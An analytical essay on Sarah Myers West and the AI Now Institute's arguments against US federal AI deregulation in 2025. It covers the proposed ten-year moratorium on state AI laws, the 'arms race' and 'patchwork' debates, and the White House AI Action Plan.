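# Sarah Myers West on US federal AI policy under the second Trump administration

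## West, AI Now and the argument over deregulation, January to June 2025

Sarah Myers West is co-executive director, with Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute (AI Now), a US research and advocacy organisation that studies the power of companies building artificial intelligence and presses governments to regulate them. She was previously Senior Advisor on AI at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where, according to her AI Now biography, she worked on competition and consumer protection. Since January 2025 she has criticised the second Trump administration's AI policy, which is meant to lift federal rules on AI companies and discourage states from writing their own.

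AI Now publishes research reports, organises coalitions and argues its case in the press. In October 2026, it held a People's AI Assembly in New York with the media organisation More Perfect Union, and West appeared on C-SPAN to discuss how the government should regulate AI, according to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*. AI Now's fullest statement on deregulation is *Artificial Power*, which West wrote with Kak and Kate Brennan, also of AI Now, and published on 3 June 2025. In the introduction, the three repeat Kak and West's 2023 claim that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". They are less concerned with whether a given chatbot is useful than with who controls the market it comes from.

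### Orders, preemption, floors and ceilings

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it. In *AI Executive Order Presentation*, Sehgal (2026) reminded Vermont legislators that courts can review whether an order is a constitutional use of the president's authority.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land", as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* explains. Congress can write preemption into a statute, and courts can also infer it, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once. Either way, a president generally needs a statute to override state law.

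Preemption comes in two main forms. A federal floor is a national minimum standard that leaves states free to set stricter rules. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act, which lets states require cleaner water than the federal standard but not allow dirtier water. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules than the national standard. In this debate, "the moratorium" is the provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. It would have restricted states as a ceiling does, but without setting a federal standard.

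### Federal policy at the start of 2025

Congress had passed no general law on AI, so federal policy consisted largely of an executive order that President Biden had signed in October 2023. Brennan, Kak and West counted that order among the few "bright spots" of the Biden years because it put conditions on the government's own use and purchase of AI. CAIDP's *Request for Information* records that Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and signed Executive Order 14179 three days later. The new order withdrew existing policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". It also established a US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted in a client alert on Mondaq, and required White House officials to draft an action plan to that end.

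The White House asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. The Federal Register (2025) published the request on 6 February, with a deadline of 15 March, and NITRD's official web page, *Comments Received in Response to*, holds 10,068 responses. Just Security's account of them begins with a list of respondents that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several think tanks, but not AI Now. No submission from AI Now has come to light, though there may be one among the more than ten thousand files. The Open Markets Institute, which holds similar views, did take part. In *Open Markets Proposes Alternative to the OSTP's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, the institute objected that the White House was equating innovation with the protection of five monopolistic companies.

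### What the companies said in 2023

The first chapter of *Artificial Power*, *AI's False Gods* (AI Now Institute, 2025), makes the report's case against deregulation, starting with the companies' own record. In 2023 AI companies said they favoured regulation, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that it was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against what the chapter calls a minor safety provision, evidently SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Newsom with worries about California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill.

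Brennan, Kak and West attribute the reversal to politics, arguing that the companies dropped their support for guardrails as power shifted towards deregulation. The dates don't fit this explanation well. OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, when Biden was in office and the election was more than two months away, and the politicians the three quote on OpenAI's side were Democrats. They do say that the federal mood had begun to turn late in Biden's term, but the speech they cite, by his national security adviser Jake Sullivan, was given in October 2024, after OpenAI had opposed the bill. It seems likelier that the companies were comfortable with regulation as a general idea but became uncomfortable when a legislature had a bill ready to pass.

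OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House makes it harder to believe that the company sincerely wanted one federal law when it opposed a state's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the submission, in which OpenAI proposed a framework for "voluntary partnership" with the federal government and complained about the "patchwork" of proposed AI rules. That proposal falls well short of the binding regulation Altman had called essential. The companies' public position has continued to change. In September 2026, several technology leaders called for AI development to slow down. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at AI Now, responded by questioning their ability and willingness to control the technology, according to the institute's summary.

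*Artificial Power* also criticises people who wanted regulation for other reasons. It argues that fear of human extinction from AI crowded out attention to harms that were already happening, and that most of the safety work this fear inspired was voluntary and led by industry. This position separates AI Now from many of the groups that backed SB 1047, even when they want lawmakers to vote the same way.

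### When the arms-race argument appears

The arms-race argument is the claim that the US must hold back from regulating AI companies to stay ahead of China. Brennan, Kak and West write that industry has used it since the mid-2010s mainly to resist regulation, including a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. West went further on 23 July 2025, when she told Hendrix (2025), in *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends*, a Tech Policy Press podcast, that corporate leaders bring up the race any time Congress is close to passing a law on their sector. Her examples were the antitrust package and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill to make companies assess the effects of their automated decision systems. She called the idea of an arms race "a self-serving PR tactic".

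There is good evidence that the industry has used foreign competition as an argument against antitrust measures. The AI Now Institute gathered it in 2023, and some of that text reappeared in the documents of a House hearing on 2 April 2025 (AI Now Institute, 2025). The evidence includes the notes that Mark Zuckerberg took into a congressional hearing in 2018, which a press photographer captured and which included the words "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In September 2021 the lobby group CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that the House antitrust bills endangered national security. One of its objections was that limits on mergers would bind US firms but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior security officials then sent a letter making similar arguments, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked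 to or funded by the big technology companies. There is also a clear example on privacy from September 2022, when a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce invoked the "global race with China" against a federal privacy bill.

There is much less evidence for West's other example, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. AI Now's 2023 text says only that similar arguments were starting to emerge on algorithmic accountability. Its one illustration is the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" in general terms. Nobody in that passage cites China as a reason to oppose the Act itself. The Act never reached a floor vote, so "close to passing" overstates its progress.

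West's "any time" is a problem too. To show that companies cite competition with China when a bill is near, she would need to show that they cite it less often when no bill is near. If they make the argument all the time, it will coincide with every bill. Transformer's May 2026 history of the argument, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, suggests that they also make it when no bill is near. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most tasks) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee about Chinese military spending on AI while his company was winning Pentagon contracts. Both were making sales pitches, not responding to a bill. AI Now itself wrote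 in 2023 that the race had grown from "a sporadic talking point" into an institutionalised position.

Timing is weak evidence of motive, since sincere opponents of a bill also speak up when it is about to pass. Zuckerberg's notes and the ties of the twelve officials are stronger evidence, as is the conclusion of one official who looked into Altman's 2017 claim and decided "it was just being used as a sales pitch". But Transformer also acknowledges that some who warn about China are "true believers with legitimate concerns", and a company can profit from an argument that is correct.

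### Public money for private bets

Brennan, Kak and West argue that in the past two years companies have begun citing competition with China to obtain investment, subsidies and government contracts, as well as freedom from rules. They call this "AI arms race 2.0". The largest firms have staked their future on ever bigger models, which need enormous data centres. Seven technology companies, most of them heavily invested in AI, make up more than 30 per cent of the S&P 500 share index, so a collapse in AI would drag down the whole market. If the government supplies land, power and guaranteed purchases, and demand then falls short, taxpayers and electricity customers bear part of the loss. They call public investment of this kind "at best a hedge, and at worst a subsidy" for the companies' bets.

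West told Hendrix on the podcast that the argument revived just as the investment firm Sequoia and the bank Goldman Sachs published reports warning of a possible AI bubble. The best-known of those reports date from June 2024. AI Now had published *AI Nationalism(s)*, its own survey of national AI industrial policies, in March 2024, so governments were already moving towards state support before the warnings came. *Artificial Power* makes a similar mistake about timing. It presents Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with SoftBank, as a response to DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that performed on a par with leading American ones at far smaller scale. OpenAI announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, one day after R1 appeared.

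These errors don't undermine the argument about who carries the risk, because it doesn't depend on the timing of anyone's statements. It doesn't depend on there being a bubble either, since a public subsidy to a profitable industry is still a subsidy and is arguably harder to defend.

The race has cost some technology companies a great deal, which is more awkward for West's description of it as a "PR tactic". Washington used the race to justify limits on chip exports, which closed off markets for Nvidia and displeased Oracle. *Artificial Power* acknowledges this, calling the race a "double-edged sword". It also concedes that the Trump administration kept up the government's antitrust cases against Google and Meta, but doubts that the administration meant to weaken the industry's hold on AI.

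### Whether regulation slows innovation or helps China

One argument against regulation is that rules take time and money to comply with, which burdens small firms and newcomers most because they have no legal department. Another is that a few months' delay could matter a lot if AI will decide military and economic power. Senator Ted Cruz wanted the US to beat China by innovating, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, a report on a congressional hearing in spring 2026, quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, saying that the US must keep "a decisive lead". The law professor Angela Huyue Zhang argues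 that China's lenient approach may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

China does regulate, however. In 2023, AI Now Institute researchers pointed to its growing body of data protection law and its antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent. According to Abiri, China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the blanket licensing in an earlier draft but kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict content controls. The loosening of the draft is consistent with Zhang's point, but the remaining requirements contradict the idea that Chinese companies work without rules while American ones are burdened with paperwork.

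It is also unclear whether China is racing to build AGI. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. This weakens the claim that whoever reaches AGI first takes everything. Even without a race to AGI, the US and China would still be commercial and military rivals, and President Xi Jinping called AI "a strategic technology" in April 2025.

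Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, grants for the sake of argument that there is a race and asks whether deregulation would help to win it. He thinks not, chiefly because no lead lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. The same figures could support the opposite conclusion, since even a small slowdown might lose a two per cent lead. *Regulate or Compete?* reached the same policy as Abiri from the opposite premise, that the American lead was large enough to allow guardrails even if they slowed innovation somewhat. The two arguments rest on incompatible views of the lead, so anyone who wants guardrails has to choose between them.

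Brennan, Kak and West end their chapter by saying that "well-crafted regulation" can help innovation, since stable rules and real competition let new companies in. They offer no evidence there and refer readers to the proposals later in the report, which include action by the states. Abiri cites companies' reports that well-designed governance speeds up their development work, and reviews of environmental regulation that find its effects on competitiveness are generally small and that it can prompt cleaner technology. But he notes that much of the research concerns environmental rules, so for AI this is an argument by analogy. The effect on innovation probably also differs from rule to rule. An antitrust remedy that stops a cloud provider from shutting out rivals would help newcomers directly, while a duty to document and test models might cost them more than it costs Google.

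## The ten-year moratorium and the state laws AI Now defended, May to July 2025

Three weeks before AI Now published *Artificial Power*, a House committee approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws. The moratorium, Section 43201(c) of the bill, would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing existing or future laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung, 2026, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*).

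### What the moratorium would have forbidden

The bill defined an automated decision system as any computational process, including ordinary data analytics, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". Programs that rank job applicants or score prospective tenants would have counted. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide sympathetic to the proposal, acknowledge that the definitions were broad and set out the exceptions. States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use or that treated it like any comparable technology. A general ban on deceptive business practices would therefore have survived, but a privacy rule that required impact assessments only from companies using AI might not have.

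*Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) collected eight responses to the bill for Tech Policy Press, and several questioned whether its exceptions would work. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports pointed out that many AI products do things no earlier technology could. If no comparable technology makes realistic deepfakes, a court can't easily tell whether a deepfake law treats AI equally. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union noticed that the bill joined its exceptions with the word "and". Read literally, the bill required a state law to meet every condition at once, including that its purpose was to remove barriers to AI or speed up things like permits, which is the purpose of few privacy or civil rights laws.

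Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, dismissed such worries. He told critics to read the bill and said states could still enforce any law that did not specifically target AI. In the AI Now Institute's *Californians would lose AI protections under bill advancing in Congress*, Kak called it reasonable to think that California's privacy law would survive, but risky to count on the courts agreeing. Obernolte was probably right about what the drafters wanted, and a court might well have sided with him, since courts often presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law. But states would still have had to win that argument in court, perhaps law by law.

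### From ten years to five, and the Senate vote

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Byrd rule excludes provisions with little bearing on the budget from such bills. Supporters pointed to $500 million in the same part of the bill for modernising federal computer systems with AI. Obernolte argued that it made no sense to spend this money while a thousand state bills could interfere with the work.

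The House passed the bill on 22 May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz introduced a nearly identical moratorium, but without the House's exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. His text mentioned federal broadband money, but the ban would have applied whether or not a state took it. Cruz revised the text after the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, raised concerns. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state level powers* describes the new version as a "temporary pause" that tied a state's access to federal infrastructure money to compliance. A state that turned down the new broadband funds could, in principle, have kept its AI laws. The White House included a similar idea in the Action Plan a few weeks later.

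Senators also added exceptions to the moratorium and discussed shortening it to five years, but it was losing support among Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors and a coalition of 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had backed the moratorium, turned against it. She warned that it could weaken protections for children, creators and conservative groups, and wanted Congress to pass federal protections before blocking state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

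### Kak and West's defence of the state laws

In a joint statement, one of the eight responses that Hendrix published on 23 May, Kak and West argued that state legislators of both parties were responding to serious harms to their constituents with targeted rules that were easy to administer. Many of these rules, they wrote, addressed uses of AI that "simply should not be allowed at all". They said that in most cases technology lobbyists had fought the rules hard and even whittled them down to the bare minimum, so the industry's complaint about a burdensome patchwork was "not grounded in fact".

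As evidence, they cited laws against AI-generated deepfake pornography in two-thirds of states and laws on deceptive AI-generated election material in half. At least eleven states had introduced bills on health insurers' use of AI to deny claims. Tennessee and California had passed laws to protect artists from unauthorised use of their likeness. Other bills required companies to tell people when an algorithm affected decisions about their healthcare, job, housing or education. Some of these examples were enacted laws and others only proposals, a difference that also matters for the other side's figures.

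The statement appears to end with a slip. Kak and West call the state laws "the ceiling of what we should be looking for, not the floor", which would mean that states should go no further. But they had just written that states were "tinkering at the edges of the problem" and had much more to do, and two days earlier Kak had told a House subcommittee that "we should be treating these measures as the floor, not the ceiling". The slip may have been theirs or an editor's, since Tech Policy Press lightly edited the responses. AI Now's repost, credited to Kak and Myers-West, has the same wording.

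That hearing was on 21 May, a week after the full committee approved the moratorium, and Kak testified without West. In the transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026), she relies on individual cases more than the joint statement does. She described a system that cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas, and another that falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. Both cases concerned public benefits, so they support rules for states' own use of AI as well as for companies. She also spoke about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide, and blamed a Character.AI chatbot for his death.

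Kak cited his death to answer the claim that existing law is enough. She said that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that some harms can't be remedied afterwards. This is her best argument, because general consumer and injury law mostly works after the damage is done. She also said that harmful products would not have spread if general rules worked, but that goes too far, since companies also break laws that work fairly well. Jake Karr of New York University, another of Hendrix's contributors, noted that people suing Character.AI under ordinary state law had already had some success.

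In an interview that the AI Now Institute excerpted, Kak called the moratorium "unconscionable on any timescale". She argued that the past decade of social media showed that governments can hardly catch up once harmful business models are established. On that view, a shorter moratorium would not have helped much, because the first few years matter most.

### The patchwork argument

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, testified beside Kak in support of the moratorium. He made the patchwork argument that differing state AI laws burden companies so much that one national rule should replace them. He told the subcommittee that, with more than 1,000 AI measures pending, an entrepreneur could face hundreds of different definitions, compliance requirements and liability threats. In his response to Tech Policy Press, Thierer stressed that states could still use their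 consumer protection, civil rights and product defect laws, and could pass new laws that did not single out AI. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, also endorsed a moratorium. He had signed his state's broad AI law in 2024 but now wanted Congress to override it.

Obernolte denied that the moratorium was a gift to the largest companies. He said they could cope with a thousand state laws, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Marc Bhargava, an investor at General Catalyst, told the subcommittee that his digital-asset company had struggled against a larger rival because it lacked the lawyers to deal with each state's rules. But the large companies also wanted uniformity. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a patchwork would be "a real mess and very difficult to offer services under", as quoted in *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*.

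Kak called the argument about start-ups a "smokescreen", according to *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (2025). Her testimony suggests why. Small AI companies depend on the largest ones for computing power and access to customers, and many small businesses buy AI systems without the information they need to judge them. Both are real problems for small firms, but neither makes it cheaper to comply with state law.

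She answered Obernolte's patchwork complaint more directly in comments excerpted by the AI Now Institute. She said the most sweeping laws, in California and Colorado, mostly required companies to be open about when they use AI, and laws elsewhere targeted the worst actors. This understates Colorado's law, which also requires risk assessments for AI used in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. Kak told the subcommittee these assessments were "the stuff of common sense". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the law's scope was absurdly unclear. The law exempts calculators and spellcheckers unless they become a substantial factor in an important decision.

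"Not grounded in fact" was too strong. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who attacked the moratorium as a giveaway to the technology industry, said at the same hearing that everyone could agree a patchwork was bad for innovation, business and consumers. One can accept that differing state laws cause problems and still think that ten years without them would be worse.

### What a count of pending bills shows

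The figure of 1,000 bills shows that legislators across the country wanted to do something about AI, but it is poor evidence of what companies had to do. Most bills never become law, and just over 75 of those introduced in 2025 had been enacted or adopted when *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* appeared. Kak told the subcommittee that about half of the states' proposed legislation concerned deepfakes, which most AI companies don't sell. Obernolte first cited a thousand bills but then incorrectly referred to "a thousand different State laws".

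Later counts support Kak and West. By November 2025, 38 states had adopted more than 100 AI-related laws that year, according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* (2025), which also mentions a study that found 69 per cent of these laws put no requirements on AI developers. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, takes the fear of state overregulation seriously but calls it speculative, because the state laws then in effect did not significantly burden companies that make or use AI.

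Still, if 69 per cent of the laws did not bind developers, roughly thirty from a single year did. The figure also leaves out the employers, hospitals and landlords who use AI and have their own duties under a law like Colorado's. A strict law in one large state can matter more than dozens of mild ones. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, critics of California's privacy law say the state's market is so large that its rules become national standards in practice.

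Privacy law is the closest thing to a test of the patchwork argument. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) counts 19 different state privacy regimes and quotes an unnamed executive at a large technology company, who expected it to be legally defensible but doubted that it could ever be "technically compliant". One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a modest number of laws can be expensive if they conflict. The best evidence would be how much firms of different sizes spend to comply with the state AI laws in force. At the hearing, Kak, Thierer and Obernolte argued mostly from bills, individual cases and comparisons with Europe.

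Even if the costs are high, the patchwork argument supports a national law, which the moratorium did not contain. Obernolte said that nobody wanted the ban to last ten years and that he hoped it would last only months. He meant it to get everyone to negotiate. He also thought it had to come first, because states that had passed privacy laws became attached to them and then opposed a federal one. Trahan expected a ban to give Congress one more reason not to act. Her prediction seems more plausible, because companies already free from state AI laws would have had less reason to accept federal rules in exchange for that freedom.

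Thierer was more comfortable having no new federal rules. He and Frazier compared the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing certain taxes on the internet, and to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped them from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. They suggest that states did not need to fill the gap in either case. Bullock accepts that Congress can sensibly deregulate and preempt at the same time, but points out that the airline law was narrow. States kept their rules on airport zoning, pilot licences and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. An aviation law as broad as the moratorium would have displaced state rules on aeroplanes in general, and he found no comparably broad law that came without extensive federal regulation.

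### What AI Now wanted states to do next

AI Now wanted states to go well beyond the laws it was defending. *Artificial Power* ends with a roadmap addressed to campaigners and unions as well as lawmakers. The roadmap doesn't consistently separate proposals for states from those for federal agencies. Its main policy idea is a "zero-trust" agenda that AI Now first set out in 2023 with two other advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Accountable Tech. Under this agenda, governments would enforce existing laws vigorously and adopt simple bans on the most harmful uses. Companies would have to prove, at every stage from development to use, that their systems work as claimed and are not harmful.

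The proposed bans cover emotion detection, social scoring, and the use of AI to deny health insurance claims or replace public school teachers. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built, would have to publish detailed information about their training data. Companies would have to test particular applications for safety and efficacy before releasing them. They could not use foundation models in settings such as nuclear facilities until the models had passed traditional safety engineering tests.

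This agenda is far more demanding than a law against deepfake pornography. Kak and West could defend the existing state laws as light and targeted, but not zero-trust rules. If many states adopted their own standards of proof, companies would have a much stronger case against the patchwork of state laws than they had in May 2025. Supporters would have to show that the rules prevented enough harm to justify their cost, or persuade Congress to set a strong federal floor. Kak asked the subcommittee for one on data privacy.

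Companies can use detailed personal data to charge each customer a different price or offer each worker different pay. In February 2025 AI Now and a coalition of other groups proposed an outright ban on prices and wages set individually from surveillance data. A business claiming an exception would have to show that it qualified. By the time the roadmap appeared, legislators in California, Colorado, Georgia and Illinois had introduced bills on algorithmic pricing and wage-setting.

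The roadmap also asks campaigners to press local governments about data centres. It argues that states and towns offer large tax breaks to attract them, while job forecasts often don't separate permanent posts from temporary construction work. Residents may also face higher energy costs and pressure on their water supply. Citizens Action Coalition, an Indiana group, had called for a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and local campaigns in the Netherlands and Chile had led to pauses in construction. The federal moratorium probably wouldn't have affected most local action of this kind, since zoning and tax rules regulate buildings and companies more than AI. But its definition of an AI system included "hardware", which a data centre company might have tried to use to challenge local rules.

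Andrea Dehlendorf, a senior fellow at AI Now, contributed the roadmap's section on workers. She urged unions to join with privacy and racial justice groups to write their own state and local proposals instead of only resisting the industry's. As an example of what unions can win, she cited an agreement between a Pennsylvania public employees' union and Governor Josh Shapiro that set up a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI.

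West had argued for state action before the moratorium. In 2024, when she was AI Now's managing director, she told ABC News that she welcomed SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, because it tried to reduce harms before products reached the market. In the interview, which AI Now excerpted, she said many current risks remained unaddressed, including bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or control access to healthcare, and she wanted lawmakers to apply the bill's preventive approach to a wider set of harms. She said Congress was "kind of stuck", which left "a really important role for the states".

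West was more sceptical of audits, in which outside examiners check a company's AI system. When Senator Chuck Schumer's office was working on AI legislation, she objected to its emphasis on audits, saying that under-resourced third parties would have to police "multibillion-dollar tech giants". In the same comments, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, she cited local bans on facial recognition as regulation that had worked. The roadmap also prefers bans, on the grounds that audits and risk assessments have often strengthened the leading companies.

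But it also calls for independent testing, and Kak defended Colorado's impact assessments before the House. These positions are consistent if audits support bans rather than replace them. A zero-trust system would still need many skilled examiners to check the proof that companies submit. According to the roadmap, only two federal enforcement agencies, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, were known to have the necessary technical staff in January 2025, and both teams had since shrunk considerably. A state that adopted the agenda would have to hire its own experts.

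## The AI Action Plan and the rival People's AI Action Plan, July 2025

On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, the White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan). *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's CSET, describes 23 pages of mostly near-term proposals in three parts. One covers deregulation, research and the spread of AI through business and government, another covers data centres, chip factories and the electricity they need, and the last covers selling American AI to allies while keeping advanced chips from rivals. Breaking Defense pointed out that the Action Plan only recommends these steps. Trump signed three executive orders the same day to put parts of it into effect.

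The order on data centres, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), covers very large data centres, those that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It can also cover the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. The Commerce Department must set up financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy what a project produces. Agencies must offer federal land and look for kinds of construction work they can exempt from detailed environmental review.

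Under *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), groups of companies can propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for particular countries. The government gives the packages it selects priority access to federal loans, investment and insurance. The procurement order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires any large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to reliable AI.

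### Silicon Valley's wish list

In Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025), West said the Action Plan "reads just like a wish list from Silicon Valley". She and Kak had made much the same charge on 22 July, before they could read the plan, when they said in a joint statement published by the AI Now Institute that "Big Tech interests" had written it. They already knew what companies had asked for and which officials were in charge, and the published text largely supported their charge. CSET found that the plan adopted many suggestions from prominent respondents to the White House's consultation, including faster permits and action against state regulation. OpenAI's chief policy officer, Chris Lehane, praised the plan, according to a news report that the AI Now Institute excerpted.

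The industry did not get everything it wanted. Google and many others had stressed that the US needs immigration to keep its advantage in AI talent, but the Action Plan does not mention immigration. It also recommends tighter export controls, including new ones on components of chipmaking equipment, which would restrict what American firms can sell abroad.

On the Tech Policy Press podcast, West attributed the AI Action Plan to David Sacks, a venture capitalist; Michael Kratsios, a former executive at Scale AI; and Russell Vought, whom she linked to Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. CSET lists the plan's authors as Kratsios, Sacks and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. West's mistake about Vought hardly affects her argument about the industry's influence, since neither he nor Rubio came from a technology company. Vought did run the Office of Management and Budget (OMB),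 which was to lead the work on withholding money from states.

Her published comments also leave out much of the document, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. The Pentagon's research agency would lead a programme on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a given output, and on ways to control AI systems and protect them from attack. A centre in the Commerce Department would work with developers to test the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Institutions with federal research funding could order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers.

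*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) collects statements from several people who welcomed these measures. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI safeguards, said the Action Plan would increase oversight while avoiding "hard and fast regulations", but its treatment of state laws worried him. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) called it a missed opportunity but liked its support for evaluations and security. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, the blogger Zvi considered the proposals far better than the rhetoric around them.

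Others were mainly pleased with the deregulation. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, praised the administration for asking where government could help companies and otherwise not interfering. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought beating China required this combination of infrastructure, lighter rules and exports, but warned that Americans would need to see benefits such as lower energy bills and better healthcare before they supported it.

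West's description is more incomplete than wrong, because it leaves out the plan's safety measures. Respondents to the consultation had also asked for interpretability research and better laboratory security, so those items could be on a company's wish list as well as a safety group's. Most of the measures would help the government understand AI models without requiring companies to change them. The DNA screening rule is mandatory, but it applies to research institutions.

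### Corporate interest and national interest

West told Hendrix that under Trump "the corporate interest is being rubber-stamped as the national interest". She thought the goal of global dominance had become a reason to bet on a few firms. She told Defense One that national monopolies "end up stifling innovation in the long term". She appealed to history in both interviews but gave no historical examples.

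The executive orders are better evidence for her argument. The data centre order offers public money to projects that few companies can afford, much as *Artificial Power* had warned the month before. The Action Plan also calls for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden and of existing FTC orders, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Relaxing such an order could directly benefit the company under it.

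Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition, another guest on the podcast, said the Defense Department had intervened on national security grounds when Virginia considered bills requiring transparency about data centres' energy use. If her account is right, officials used national security to keep residents from learning how much electricity data centres were using, which is close to what West was describing.

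But some proposals would help smaller organisations. The administration wanted to develop a financial market for computing power, so that start-ups and academics would not need long contracts with the largest cloud companies. It also backed open models, which anyone can download and modify. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the Action Plan's answers on computing power, data and talent "severely lacking", according to Iyer. His complaint is fair as a criticism of scale, but a government that only wanted to create monopolies would have little reason to include these proposals.

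When Hendrix suggested that the government now seemed to exist to serve technology firms' goals, West agreed, but said the same inversion "took place under the last administration too". She cited Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, who had said the government needed to be a better customer to the industry. Federal support for the build-out also predated Trump, whose data centre order replaced an order on AI infrastructure that Biden had signed on 14 January 2025, in his last week in office.

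This concession complicates her explanation for the Action Plan. She said "people is policy", meaning the plan reflected the investors and executives Trump had brought into government. But if the relationship was already close under Biden, those appointments can't be the whole cause. The companies' size and their importance to the military probably mattered under both presidents.

### Workers and data centres

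The Action Plan promises a "worker-first AI agenda". The Labor Department would pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI, where money is available, and set up a research hub to study AI's effects on work. The Treasury would clarify that employers can often pay for AI training tax-free. Mina Narayanan, a CSET analyst, told Defense One that the retraining proposals could help prepare the workforce for AI.

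West called the offer "a feint at economic populism". She wanted workers to decide "whether and under what conditions" employers introduce the technology, a decision that comes before retraining. She was right that none of the workforce proposals gives employees or unions a say over deployment, and Gerety noted that the Action Plan doesn't mention unionisation. But "feint" also implies that the administration wasn't serious about the offer, which is harder to show. Gerety's point that the administration had gutted some of the agencies responsible for retraining is stronger evidence of that than the proposals themselves.

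West doubted that data centres would bring many jobs, since so few people work in them. She had tried to check the footnotes in *Infrastructure is Destiny*, a paper OpenAI was circulating to promote data centres. She said the links tended to break or lead to figures from the company's consultants in a paper that was not public. This is a good reason not to rely on OpenAI's numbers, but it doesn't show that they are too high. The Action Plan gives no job total for data centres. It describes shortages of electricians and heating and cooling technicians, and proposes to train more.

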